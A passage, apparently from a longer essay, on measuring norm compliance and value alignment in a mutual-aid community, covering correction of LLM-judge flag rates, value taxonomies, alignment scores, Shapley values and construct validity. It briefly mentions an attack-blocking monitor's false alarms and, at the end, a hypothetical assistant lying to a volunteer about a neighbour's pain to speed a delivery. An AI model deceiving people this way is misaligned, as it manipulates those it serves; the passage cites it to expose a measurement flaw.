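A community that publishes the percentage of records its judge has flagged is reporting a mixture of violations and mistakes. It can separate them if it knows two things about the judge. Sensitivity is the share of violating records that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of compliant records that it clears. The flagged records consist of violations that the judge caught and compliant records that it flagged by mistake:

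flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

Suppose the judge flags 3% of 10,000 records, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% (invented figures). The true violation rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%. That is roughly 128 violating records, of which the judge flagged about 103. The other 197 of its 300 flags, about two-thirds, are false. False flags outnumber correct ones, even though the judge is right about 98% of compliant records, because there are far more compliant records than violating ones.

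Formal monitors can also raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. If ten runs in 10,000 contained an attack, Tether would make ten correct blocks and about 470 false ones, given its error rates. Sistla and colleagues themselves warn that most blocks in real use will be false alarms. A person should therefore read a flagged record before the community penalises anyone.

When violations are rare, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. The table keeps the flagged rate at 3% and the sensitivity at 80%.

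| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.75% |
| 99% | 2.5% |
| 98% | 1.3% |
| 97% | 0% |

If the assumed specificity is below 97%, the formula returns a negative number, so the assumption is inconsistent with the flagged rate. Sensitivity affects this estimate less, since lowering it from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only from 1.3% to 1.7%.

The community has to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set labeled by people, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, and the size of that set limits what the community can conclude. If the judge wrongly flagged 4 of 200 compliant records, its estimated specificity would be 98%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 95% to 99%. The true violation rate could then be anything from zero to about 2.8%. With 3,000 compliant records, that range would narrow to roughly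 0.6–1.9%, before allowing for uncertainty about sensitivity.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include this uncertainty in the result. The researchers used a language model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (its sensitivity) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (its specificity). The researchers then recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for the model's accuracy, and reported the range of the middle 95% of results.

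For the community, reviewing the flags directly may take less work than measuring the judge's specificity precisely. People could read all 300 flagged records and count the real violations without assuming how often the judge is wrong. They would still need to check a random sample of unflagged records to estimate how many violations the judge missed.

### When the judge's accuracy is unknown or uneven

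A flagged rate of zero proves little without an estimate of the judge's sensitivity, because a judge that cannot recognise violations also flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined judge models on agents that handle real transactions and found a sensitivity of about 20%. It concludes that a judge's reported violation rate of 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate without independent human data.

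The same study warns against using a sensitivity measured on one unit to correct a rate measured on another. Suppose a judge detects 80% of conversations that contain a leak, because most of them contain several leaking messages and it needs to detect only one. It may detect far fewer than 80% of the individual leaking messages, so using the 80% figure to correct the message-level rate would underestimate the number of leaking messages.

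The formula also needs a judge that flags violating records more often than compliant ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. If the judge flags both equally often, the denominator is zero and the flagged rate contains no information about violations. If the difference is small, the correction becomes unstable, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the confidence interval can widen sharply. The community should then improve the judge or rely on human reviewers, because a more elaborate calculation won't recover the missing information.

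Correction is harder when accuracy varies from case to case, because the formula assumes a single sensitivity and specificity. Suppose (again with invented figures) that the judge catches 95% of messages that name a diagnosis but only 30% of hints such as "can't have sugar". In the calibration set, 80% of the violating messages named a diagnosis, so the overall sensitivity was 82%. Then the app starts to block named diagnoses, and hints come to make up 80% of violations. Sensitivity falls to 43%, but nobody measures it again, so the formula still uses 82%. If 2% of messages violate the clause both before and after the change, the corrected rate will fall from 2% to about 1%, and the community will wrongly report that violations have halved.

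Calibrating the judge separately for each clause and each common type of violation reduces this error. An average over clauses can mislead. Mishra and colleagues' judge, for example, was right 65% of the time on one policy and never on another. A supplier's update to an assistant is another reason to recalibrate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that researchers can reuse a calibration for a different model only if the judge makes the same errors on both.

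The study also describes a method that does not assume constant accuracy. People label a random sample of the same records that the judge has assessed, and their violation rate becomes the starting point. The judge's verdicts then adjust for chance differences between the sample and the whole:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ is small when the judge's verdicts are mostly noise. Suppose people find violations in 1.3% of 1,000 sampled records, while the judge flags 3.4% of the sample and 3% of all 10,000 records. With λ = 0.3, the estimate is 1.3% + 0.3 × (3% − 3.4%), or about 1.2%. The judge contributes little here, and the community would have to label a new random sample for each reporting period. But a shift from diagnoses to hints would not bias the estimate if the labellers recognise the hints.

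## Scoring how far behaviour promotes a value

Even a perfectly corrected violation rate measures only norm compliance. Marta's community had no violations, yet its app refused help to someone who had offered help twelve times. To measure value consistency, the community needs an alignment score, which measures how far behaviour, or a set of norms, moves a system towards states that are better according to a value. To calculate this score, someone must first define the value in terms of things the record contains, then work out how much the recorded events improved or worsened them.

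### From an abstract value to checkable properties

Osman and d'Inverno define a value taxonomy as a graph with two kinds of node. Label nodes are abstract words such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". Property nodes, at the ends of the branches, are conditions that a program can check in any state of the world, such as the 125% limit. Arrows run from general nodes to more specific ones and never form a loop. Each node also has an importance, such as a number or a rank.

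The following taxonomy for fairness in the mutual-aid community has three branches. Apart from the 125% limit, its contents are invented.

| Label under "fairness" | Checkable property | Importance | Members for whom it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Has asked for help no more than 125% as often as they have given it | 0.5 | 90% |
| Even workload | Has made no more than twice the median number of deliveries this month | 0.3 | 60% |
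| Access | Has had no request refused in a month when they offered help | 0.2 | 70% |

If the community uses the importances as weights, its fairness score is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.77. It could use a formula other than a weighted average, since Osman and d'Inverno require only that alignment rises as more of a value's properties hold. The access property detects what happened to Marta, but the reciprocity property cannot because it ignores refusals and offers that nobody took up.

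Osman and d'Inverno propose that a program draft the taxonomy and work out missing importances from the known ones. Ordinary members would approve or correct the result, so they wouldn't have to set the importance of every node themselves.

Researchers can also build a taxonomy from observed behaviour. *Values in the Wild* (2025) identified 3,307 values that Anthropic's assistant Claude expressed in real conversations and arranged them in four levels. Many were practical or intellectual values, such as "strategic thinking", that lists of human values rarely include. Such a taxonomy describes the values assistants tend to express, but someone must still define a checkable property for each value before a program can score behaviour against it.

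### Learning from doctors what values mean

Choosing the properties is difficult even for a familiar value. Osman notes that income inequality alone has many competing formulas, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index, and argues that researchers should learn what a value means from the people concerned. Osman and colleagues are trying to do this at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona with the four standard principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (respecting the patient's choices) and justice (treating patients fairly).

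In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues describe how they began with months of discussions with three doctors in 2023 and 2024. These discussions led to equations for beneficence and non-maleficence, but the equations captured the views of only three people.

The principles also need different types of formula. Beneficence and non-maleficence concern consequences, so their formulas compare the patient's condition before and after an action, using 13 variables such as frailty, pain and the ability to wash and eat unaided. Autonomy concerns duties, so its formula depends on whether staff informed the patient, respected the patient's wishes and avoided pressuring them, regardless of the treatment's outcome. The researchers found no usable variables for justice, because judging it requires comparing a patient's treatment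 with that of similar patients.

The mutual-aid community's values divide in a similar way. Safety depends mainly on what happens to people, but an assistant breaches privacy by revealing a diagnosis even if no harm follows. A score based only on members' well-being would miss that breach.

To include more people, the researchers designed a study that other hospitals could repeat:

1. **Build the cases.** Five professionals review 75 real cases and pick out those where an action might promote one principle and demote another. The researchers then vary the relevant details to create about 150 realistic synthetic cases.
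2. **Predict the consequences.** Ten doctors and nurses take 15 cases each. They see the diagnosis and a proposed action, and predict how the patient's condition will change.
3. **Judge the values.** Each professional then sees 45 other cases, with the predicted changes but without the diagnosis, and marks each principle as promoted, demoted or not affected. Three people judge every case.
4. **Search for a formula.** A program generates arithmetic formulas from the variables and looks for the one that best matches the judgements, with a penalty for each operation it uses.

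Everyone who judges a case sees the same predicted changes, so their disagreements are more likely to be about values than about medicine. The penalty in the last step favours simple formulas. Suppose it adds 0.02 (an invented figure) to a formula's average error for each operation, and the lowest total wins. A formula with an error of 0.20 and three operations totals 0.26, so it beats one with an error of 0.17 and eight operations, which totals 0.33.

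As the paper describes it, the search lets formulas use the professional's own judgement as an input. A formula that copied this judgement would match perfectly without any operations, so a working version must exclude that input. The search could also overfit, because with 13 variables before the action and 13 after it, a program can easily find a formula that fits 150 cases by chance. The researchers should therefore test the winning formula on cases the search didn't use.

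*Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) extends the method by using regression to estimate how far each action would promote each principle for a given patient. The program discards an action if another does at least as well on every principle and better on at least one, and lets the user choose among the rest. The paper gives no results from the questionnaires, such as how often the professionals agreed, and leaves a test on the hospital's protocols to future work.

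*Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, suggests that such assessments could help staff decide when to follow a protocol and when to break it, in situations like Jordi's with the wrong tablets.

The Hospital del Mar study concerns the meaning of each value, which corresponds to the property nodes of a taxonomy. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) instead measures how much importance language models give the same four principles. It labels each option in a clinical dilemma as promoting, violating or being neutral towards each principle, and infers a model's priorities from the options the model chooses. It rejects any dilemma in which both options promote the same principle or both violate it, because choosing between them would not show how much the model prioritises that principle.

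The mutual-aid community could adapt both methods. Members could read anonymised accounts of past exchanges and mark whether each exchange promoted fairness. Some accounts should describe exchanges in which reciprocity conflicts with access, because members' answers to those reveal most about what they mean by fairness and which of the two matters more to them.

### States, preferences and the alignment score

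A taxonomy can score a single state, but behaviour moves a community from one state to another. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) describes the world as a set of states, a set of actions and a set of transitions, in each of which an action takes the world from a state *s* to a state *s′*. A path is a series of transitions in which each begins where the previous one ended. Norms change where transitions lead. For example, paying someone a salary of 1,000 leads to a state in which they have 1,000 more if there is no tax, or 800 more if there is a 20% income tax.

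A preference, Prf(*s*, *s′*), is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much better state *s′* is than state *s* for a given value. A positive number means that the transition from *s* to *s′* is an improvement, and zero means that the two states are equally good. Each preference belongs to one agent, so two agents can score the same transition differently, and combining their preferences is a separate problem.

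The alignment of a norm with a value is the average preference over all steps of all the paths that are possible under that norm:

alignment = (sum of Prf over every step of every path) / (total number of steps)

Subtracting one norm's alignment from another's gives their relative alignment.

Listing every path quickly becomes impractical, because a game with four possible outcomes per round has more than a million paths (4¹⁰) after ten rounds. Sierra and colleagues therefore sample *x* random paths of *l* steps each, add up the preferences and divide by *x* × *l*. They treat all transitions as equally likely, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

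### A prisoner's dilemma with taxes

Sierra and colleagues test the score on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player always gains more by defecting, but both gain more if both cooperate than if both defect. They compare three norms: no tax, an incremental tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9, and a flat tax of one third. The players keep the following amounts.

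| Outcome of one game | No tax | Incremental tax | Flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each | 3 each | 4 each |
| One cooperates, the other defects | 0 and 9 | 0 and 4 | 0 and 6 |
| Both defect | 3 each | 3 each | 2 each |

A state consists of the players' accumulated gains, *x* and *y*. One way to measure inequality is the gap between them as a share of the larger amount:

*q* = |*x* − *y*| / max(*x*, *y*)

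The preference for a transition is then the fall in inequality, *q* − *q′*. Suppose both players have 10, so *q* is zero, and then one cooperates while the other defects:

- **No tax:** the gains become 10 and 19, so the preference is 0 − 9/19 = −0.47.
- **Incremental tax:** they become 10 and 14, so it is 0 − 4/14 = −0.29.
- **Flat tax:** they become 10 and 16, so it is 0 − 6/16 = −0.38.

Both taxes reduce the harm to equality, and the incremental tax reduces it more.

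"Equality" can mean different things to different people, so Sierra and colleagues define four versions of the preference. The table uses *g* for a player's own proportional gain, (*x′* − *x*)/*x′*, and *h* for the other player's. The last two columns give the score each player would calculate for the same untaxed game, starting from (10, 10).

| What the player wants | Preference | Defector's score | Cooperator's score |
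|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | *q* − *q′* | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| Equality, if it costs me nothing | (1 − *q′*) × *g* | 0.25 | 0 |
| My own gain, if equality doesn't fall | (*g* − *h*)/2 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| My own gain, whatever happens to equality | *g* | 0.47 | 0 |

All four scores are called "equality", but for the same event they range from −0.47 to 0.47 for the defector. One formula also doesn't match its description. It is meant to represent a player who wants to gain only if equality doesn't fall. Such a player should not welcome this game, yet the formula gives the defector a positive score.

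To rank the norms, Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 paths of ten games each. In most set-ups, one player chose at random while the other always made the same choice. The results, from the point of view of the player doing the scoring, were:

- **Equality:** the incremental tax always came first, with no tax and the flat tax tied behind it.
- **The two conditional versions:** all three norms tied, except when the opponent always defected. The incremental tax then came first.
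- **Own gain:** the order varied. If the player always cooperated, no tax came first and the incremental tax last. If the opponent always defected, the flat tax came last and the other two tied. If the opponent always cooperated, all three tied.

When both players chose at random, the norms tied on every version.

The flat tax tied with no tax because it reduces both players' gains by the same proportion. If they start with nothing, the ratio between their totals stays the same. The flat tax helped in the example above only because the players already had 10 each, which the tax did not apply to.

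A norm can also rank first without promoting equality. Players who start out equal cannot become more equal, so no norm can score above zero. Suppose one player always cooperates and the other chooses at random. After ten games they will have about 30 and 75 on average without tax, or 15 and 35 with the incremental tax. Inequality is then about 0.60 without tax and 0.57 with it. The scores are roughly −0.060 and −0.057 per game, so the incremental tax ranks first by a very small margin.

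The incremental tax also has a drawback that the equality score doesn't measure. Two players who cooperate keep 3 each, the same as two who defect, so mutual cooperation no longer earns them more. The simulated players could not respond to this because their choices were fixed or random, but real players might stop cooperating.

### Replacing sampled paths with a record

Sampled paths show what a norm makes possible. To score what a community actually did, a monitor can use the states in the record instead. If the record contains states *s*₀, *s*₁, … , *s*ₜ, the score is the average preference over its *t* steps:

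score = [Prf(*s*₀, *s*₁) + Prf(*s*₁, *s*₂) + … + Prf(*s*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ)] / *t*

Each event now counts as often as it really happened, so the monitor need not assume that all transitions are equally likely. This can change the score considerably. If two players with 10 each choose at random, exactly one of them defects in half of games, and the average equality score for a single game is −0.24 without tax and −0.14 with the incremental tax. Suppose instead that 100 real pairs each play one game without tax, and exactly one player defects in only ten of those games (invented figures). The recorded score is then about −0.05. Sampling random play would favour a tax that corrects behaviour which is rare among these players.

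The recorded score reflects everything that affected the community, including violations, illness and a supplier's update to an assistant. That makes it suitable for judging value consistency, but the community can't attribute the score to its norms without a comparison, such as a similar group with a different norm or a simulation that reproduces the recorded behaviour reasonably well.

The community also provides much less data than a program, which can always sample another 20,000 paths. It has a single history, which may not include a rare but serious event. Treating each member's record as a separate path gives more paths, but they are not independent, because the same exchange appears as a request in one member's record and a delivery in another's.

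Separate paths also raise the question of how to weight more and less active members. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, average the steps within each path and then average the paths, while Sierra and colleagues pool all the steps. In an invented example, Ana has nine exchanges that each score 0.1, and a newcomer has one that scores −0.5. Pooling gives (0.9 − 0.5)/10 = 0.04, so behaviour seems to promote fairness slightly. Averaging by member gives (0.1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.2. For a value such as fairness, the community should calculate both, because pooling lets the most active members outweigh someone the others treated badly.

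Gaps in the record affect the score too. Suppose a state's safety score is the share of requests that volunteers fulfilled on time. If the record confirms that 80 of 100 requests were fulfilled on time and 5 were not, the other 15 are unknown, so the score lies between 0.80 and 0.95. As with a compliance rate, the community should not leave out the unknown cases. It can publish the range instead.

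### Harm that disappears from the total

The most natural preference is a difference between two state scores. If *f*(*s*) measures how well a state satisfies a value, then Prf(*s*, *s′*) = *f*(*s′*) − *f*(*s*). The plain equality preference has this form, with *f* = −*q*, and the community could use the fairness score from its taxonomy in the same way. However, adding up the preferences along a path gives:

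[*f*(*s*₁) − *f*(*s*₀)] + [*f*(*s*₂) − *f*(*s*₁)] + … + [*f*(*s*ₜ) − *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁)] = *f*(*s*ₜ) − *f*(*s*₀)

Each state between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on where the path starts and ends. Suppose that in the untaxed game one player defects alone, which takes the gains from (10, 10) to (10, 19), and in the next game the other player does, which takes them to (19, 19). The preferences are −0.47 and 0.47, so the score is zero.

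In the mutual-aid community, if volunteers ignored older members' requests for a month and then started answering them again, the score would no longer reflect that month. Three invented communities, with fairness scores measured in five successive weeks, illustrate this problem.

| Weekly fairness scores | Average change | Average level | Lowest level | Total of all falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
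| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 |

The alignment score is the average change, which is zero for all three, so it detects neither lasting unfairness nor temporary harm. An example in Barez and Torr's paper shows the same limitation. A car that always drives slowly stays in the state "safe" and scores 0 for safety, while a norm of driving fast when safe scores about −0.22 because it can lead to an accident. These scores rank the two norms sensibly, but a car that stayed in the state "accident" would also score 0.

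Long records make the score even less informative. The total change is a preference between the first and last states, so it must lie between −1 and 1. Dividing it by the number of steps, *t*, gives a score between −1/*t* and 1/*t*. After 1,000 recorded events, a community that had gone from the best possible state to the worst would score −0.001.

One fix is to score states instead of changes. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, evaluate only the final state of each path, which would still hide a temporary fall. They mention the average or the minimum over all visited states as alternatives. The average should weight each state by its duration, so that a state lasting three days counts for more than one lasting three minutes. The minimum identifies the worst moment, but a single recording error can determine it.

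Another fix is to add up the falls separately, as in the table's last column, so that later improvements cannot offset them. Sierra and colleagues also suggest checking how much the preferences vary along a path, since some people may prefer steady progress to large swings. Neither measure detects a community that is always unfair, so the average level is needed as well.

When no later event can undo a harm, the community can record it in the state, for example by counting the members who have gone without medicine because of a missed delivery. The count never falls, so the final state still reflects a delivery that Ana missed months earlier, even if she has been punctual since.

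A preference that isn't a difference between state scores also prevents exact cancellation, but it can make the total depend on how often the app saves a state, even when the behaviour is the same. For example, the own-gain preference gives 0.47 for a rise from 10 to 19 in one step. If the record divides the same rise into two equal steps, the preferences are 0.31 and 0.24, which add up to 0.55.

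For the mutual-aid community, a reasonable choice would be to publish the time-weighted average level and the total of all falls. The original alignment score is still useful for comparing two norms over paths with the same starting state and length.

### Finding the norm that contributes most

Switching off norms one at a time can give a misleading picture of which one is responsible for a community's good or bad score, because norms often work together. For example, a fine has no effect if nobody detects violations, and detection may have little effect without a fine.

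Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. They treat the norms as the team and the alignment score as the earnings. When the norms are added one by one, each raises the score by some amount. A norm's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order.

In an invented example, the mutual-aid community considers two norms, the request limit and a cap on each volunteer's monthly deliveries.

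| Norms in force | Fairness score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 |
| Request limit only | 0.60 |
| Workload cap only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 |

The request limit adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after the cap, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The cap adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes after the request limit, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.40, the improvement from having neither norm to having both. Montes and Sierra prove that Shapley values always add up in this way.

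Their own example simulates a society of 200 agents, ten of whom try to evade tax. Four norms set the tax rates for five wealth groups, each group's share of the common fund, the chance of catching an evader, and the fine. The fund grows by 5% before the agents get it back. A search program looked for the norm settings that best promoted each of two values after ten rounds. "Equality" meant a low Gini index, and "fairness" meant that evaders ended up in the poorest group.

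| Norm | Contribution to equality | Contribution to fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting tax | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Sharing out the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Fining evaders | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Each column shows the contributions under the best settings for that value. The contributions to equality add up to 0.61, because the score rose from 0.34 without the norms to 0.95 with them. The fairness score rose from −0.59 to 0.93. Sharing out the fund contributed about as much to fairness as catching or fining evaders. Montes and Sierra explain that the best settings direct money towards the middle groups, which contain few evaders.

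The first column understates how much sharing out the fund matters for equality, because of how Montes and Sierra remove a norm. They replace it with a baseline setting, chosen so that nothing changes when all four norms are at baseline. The baseline for tax is zero, but the baseline for the fund is an equal share for every group. "Collecting tax" without the sharing norm therefore still includes sharing it equally.

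The best tax rates for equality were also fairly flat, between 20% and 35% for every group. A completely flat tax leaves the Gini index unchanged, for the same reason it left the ratio unchanged in the prisoner's dilemma. Most of the improvement must therefore come from redistributing the money, although the calculation attributes it to collection. Before acting on a Shapley value, a community should check what still happens when the calculation treats a norm as absent.

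A norm with a Shapley value of zero may still affect the score. When Montes and Sierra combined equality and fairness into one score, tax collection had a Shapley value of 0.00. This would prove that the norm had no effect only if adding a norm never lowered the score, and they found that under these settings it sometimes did. Tax collection may therefore have raised the score in some combinations of norms and lowered it in others, with the effects cancelling out.

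They also scored each set of norms on the value it was not designed for. The best norms for equality scored −0.28 on fairness, because most of the evaders ended up among the richest agents. When the search program instead maximised the lower of the two scores, it found norms that scored 0.74 on both. A community with several declared values should therefore calculate a separate score for each before changing a norm to improve any of them.

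The mutual-aid community cannot calculate Shapley values from its record alone, because the record covers only the combinations of norms that have been in force. Four norms have 16 possible combinations, and 20 norms have more than a million. Scores for the other combinations would have to come from trials or simulations. Trials without the delivery deadline could leave people without medicine, so simulation is the safer way to study that norm. The community can check the simulation by comparing its predicted score for the current norms with the recorded score. A close match would support the simulation for those norms, but it would be weaker evidence about combinations that the members have never lived under.

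## Whether a score measures the value it is named for

The community's fairness score of 0.77 is useful only if it rises and falls with how fair the community is. Social scientists call this a question of construct validity. A construct is something, such as fairness or a teacher's effectiveness, that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct it is meant to measure.

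Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harmful computer systems go wrong because their scores don't measure what they are meant to measure. Some US health programmes, for example, used software to find the patients who most needed extra care, and the software judged need by the past cost of a patient's care. Care for Black patients had often cost less than care for white patients with the same needs, because Black patients had less access to it. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

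Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate four things that are easy to confuse. For the mutual-aid community, they are:

- **Background concept:** everything that members might mean by fairness.
- **Systematized concept:** an explicit definition that links fairness to observable facts, such as reciprocity, even workload and access, with a weight for each.
- **Measurement instruments:** the code that counts requests and deliveries and combines the results.
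- **Measurements:** the resulting numbers, such as 0.77.

Developers often go straight from the first to the third. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and note that guidelines too often describe values vaguely, so developers interpret them inconsistently. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), people who evaluate AI systems still pay little attention to construct validity.

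### Testing a fairness score

A score should first be repeatable, meaning that measuring again when nothing has changed should give about the same result. Jacobs and Wallach call this test–retest reliability. They cite Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whose score on a model of teacher effectiveness went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. They also describe a British benefits system that added up wages over a rolling month, so someone paid on 30 March and 29 April could appear to have earned two salaries in one month.

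The community's workload property has a similar weakness, because it counts deliveries by calendar month. A volunteer who makes a large round of deliveries every four weeks will sometimes make two in the same month and seem overworked. Recalculating the score with months that start on different days would show how much the start day affects it.

The easiest way to test validity is to check whether the results look plausible (face validity). In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno describe fairness as not asking for help more often than one offers it, but their formula requires the number of requests divided by the number of offers to be greater than 1. The inequality is the wrong way round. Trying the formula on two imaginary members reveals the mistake, because someone who asked ten times and offered once would pass, while someone who offered twelve times and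 never asked would fail.

Content validity concerns whether the definition includes the right things and combines them in the right way. The community's score counts lending a chair and moving a wardrobe as one act of help each, so it leaves out effort, which members may consider part of fairness. A weighted average may also be the wrong way to combine the properties. If every member had a request refused in a month when they had offered help, the access figure would drop from 70% to zero, but the overall score would fall only from 0.77 to 0.63. Members who would call that community plainly unfair should reject the weighted average, even if they agree with all three properties.

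A score should also agree with other good measures of the same construct (convergent validity). The community could compare its score with members' answers to an anonymous survey about how fairly others treat them. A second score calculated from the same record would be a weaker comparison, because the two scores could share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Several of these models use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, so they may agree with each other while all missing crimes that led to no arrest.

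The opposite danger is that a score partly measures something else, which is a failure of discriminant validity. The fairness score fails badly here because it counts members who never use the app as fairly treated. They have made no requests or deliveries, so they are within the request limit, aren't overworked, and have never been refused anything. If everyone stopped using the app, the score would be a perfect 1.0. Counting only active members would fix this, but it would also drop anyone who had given up after being treated badly, so the community should publish how many people the score leaves out.

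Finally, a valid score should help predict related outcomes it doesn't include, such as complaints or members leaving (predictive validity). It should also fit what people already know about the construct (hypothesis validity). For example, when the app began counting offers instead of completed help, people in Marta's position could ask for help again, so the score should have risen.

Passing one of these tests doesn't fully establish that a score is valid, because validity is a matter of degree and depends on the setting. A score that is valid for the single parents would be invalid for the group that supports older people, where nobody expects balanced give and take. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to models used as judges, whose errors carry over into any score that relies on them.

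### When reasonable measures disagree

Two measures can both seem valid but rank communities differently. Suppose communities A and B each have 100 members, who may ask for help at most 125% as often as they give it. In A, ten members have reached 130%. In B, two members have reached 1,000%. Everyone else is within the limit.

To compare the number of excess requests as well, suppose each of A's ten gave help 60 times and asked for it 78 times, while each of B's two gave help once and asked for it ten times.

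| Measure of unfairness | Community A | Community B | Fairer community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members over the limit | 10 | 2 | B |
| Total excess over 125%, in percentage points | 10 × 5 = 50 | 2 × 875 = 1,750 | A |
| Total requests above the limit | 10 × 3 = 30 | 2 × 8.75 = 17.5 | B |

All of these calculations are correct. The number of members measures how widespread the imbalance is, the total percentage how extreme it is, and the number of requests how much extra work it causes. As with the four readings of equality in the prisoner's dilemma, the disagreement is about what the value means. The community could publish all three figures, but if it wants a single ranking, it has to decide which matters most.

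Jacobs and Wallach describe a dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a tool used in the US justice system to score defendants on their risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true, because when the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool whose high-risk scores are equally accurate for both will generally wrongly rate one group as high risk more often.

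The following invented example shows why. Each group has 100 people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of those, people who reoffend | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| People who don't reoffend but were rated high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A high-risk rating is right 80% of the time in both groups, which meets Northpointe's standard. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to receive that rating in group 1 as in group 2, which fails a standard of equal false positive rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing between the two standards means choosing between values, and that describing this choice only in mathematical terms hides it from the people it affects most.

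### Combining several people and several values

Another choice arises when members disagree about how a change affects each value. Suppose the community is considering sending all requests through a coordinator instead of to the whole group. Ana thinks this would be fairer, because the coordinator would share out the work, but worse for privacy, because one person would learn everything. Jordi thinks it would be less fair, because the coordinator would have favourites, but better for privacy, because fewer people would see each request. They each rate the change's effect on each value from −1 to 1.

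| | Fairness | Privacy | Average for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Jordi | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower rating for each value | −1 | −1 | |

The community wants to weigh both values equally, which it does by averaging, and to protect whoever is worse off, which it does by taking the lower score. The same ratings give different results depending on which step comes first. If it averages each person's ratings and then takes the lower average, the result is 0, and the change looks neutral. If it takes the lower rating for each value and then averages those, the result is −1, and the change looks as bad as possible.

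Averaging each person's ratings before finding the worse-off person lets someone's gain on one value make up for their loss on another. Taking the lowest rating for each value before averaging counts a loss on either value as a loss, even if the same person gains on the other. The second order can never give the higher result, because the lowest rating for a value is never above any particular person's rating. Someone who wanted the change to look good would therefore average first.

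Sierra and colleagues point out that the order makes no difference if both steps are plain averages. Here the result would be 0 either way. But plain averages give no special protection to the worse-off person, so using them to avoid the problem would mean giving up one of the community's aims. Sierra and colleagues leave the choice of combining rule to future work.

### Who may choose the rule

*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes combining values as a problem of ethics and collective choice as well as optimisation. No calculation can show that Ana and Jordi's community should average first. Osman and d'Inverno suggest that who should decide depends on the setting. A company might set an assistive robot's values in advance, an elected board of medics might agree on a hospital's values, and the users of uHelp might vote on theirs.

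They also expect members to agree on the abstract concepts while engineers define the checkable properties. That division gives engineers too much power. Members could agree on "balanced give and take" and leave an engineer to decide whether to count offenders or add up the excess, and that choice determines whether A or B is rated fairer.

Wallach and colleagues offer a better division, in which people write an explicit definition before anyone builds an instrument. People who cannot read the code can then still argue about what the instrument should measure. In their own work on text that demeans social groups, one example that came up was calling people with disabilities "inspirational", which people without that experience could easily have left out.

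The community could describe rules A and B to its members in plain language and ask which is fairer, and why. It should do this before calculating its score under each rule, because members and the app's operator may otherwise choose the rule that makes them look better. A majority vote may still be unfair to a minority. If most members give and receive about equally, they could choose a rule under which refusals to a few frail members hardly count. Those members should have a separate figure for how they are treated, whatever the majority decides about the overall score.

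### Values that outcomes leave out

Some people object that a score based on outcomes, like that of Sierra and colleagues, misses values about how someone acts. A breach of privacy that causes no harm doesn't lower such a score, and a lie can raise it. For example, the score may rise if Pau's assistant gets medicine delivered a day earlier by falsely telling a volunteer that a neighbour is in severe pain.

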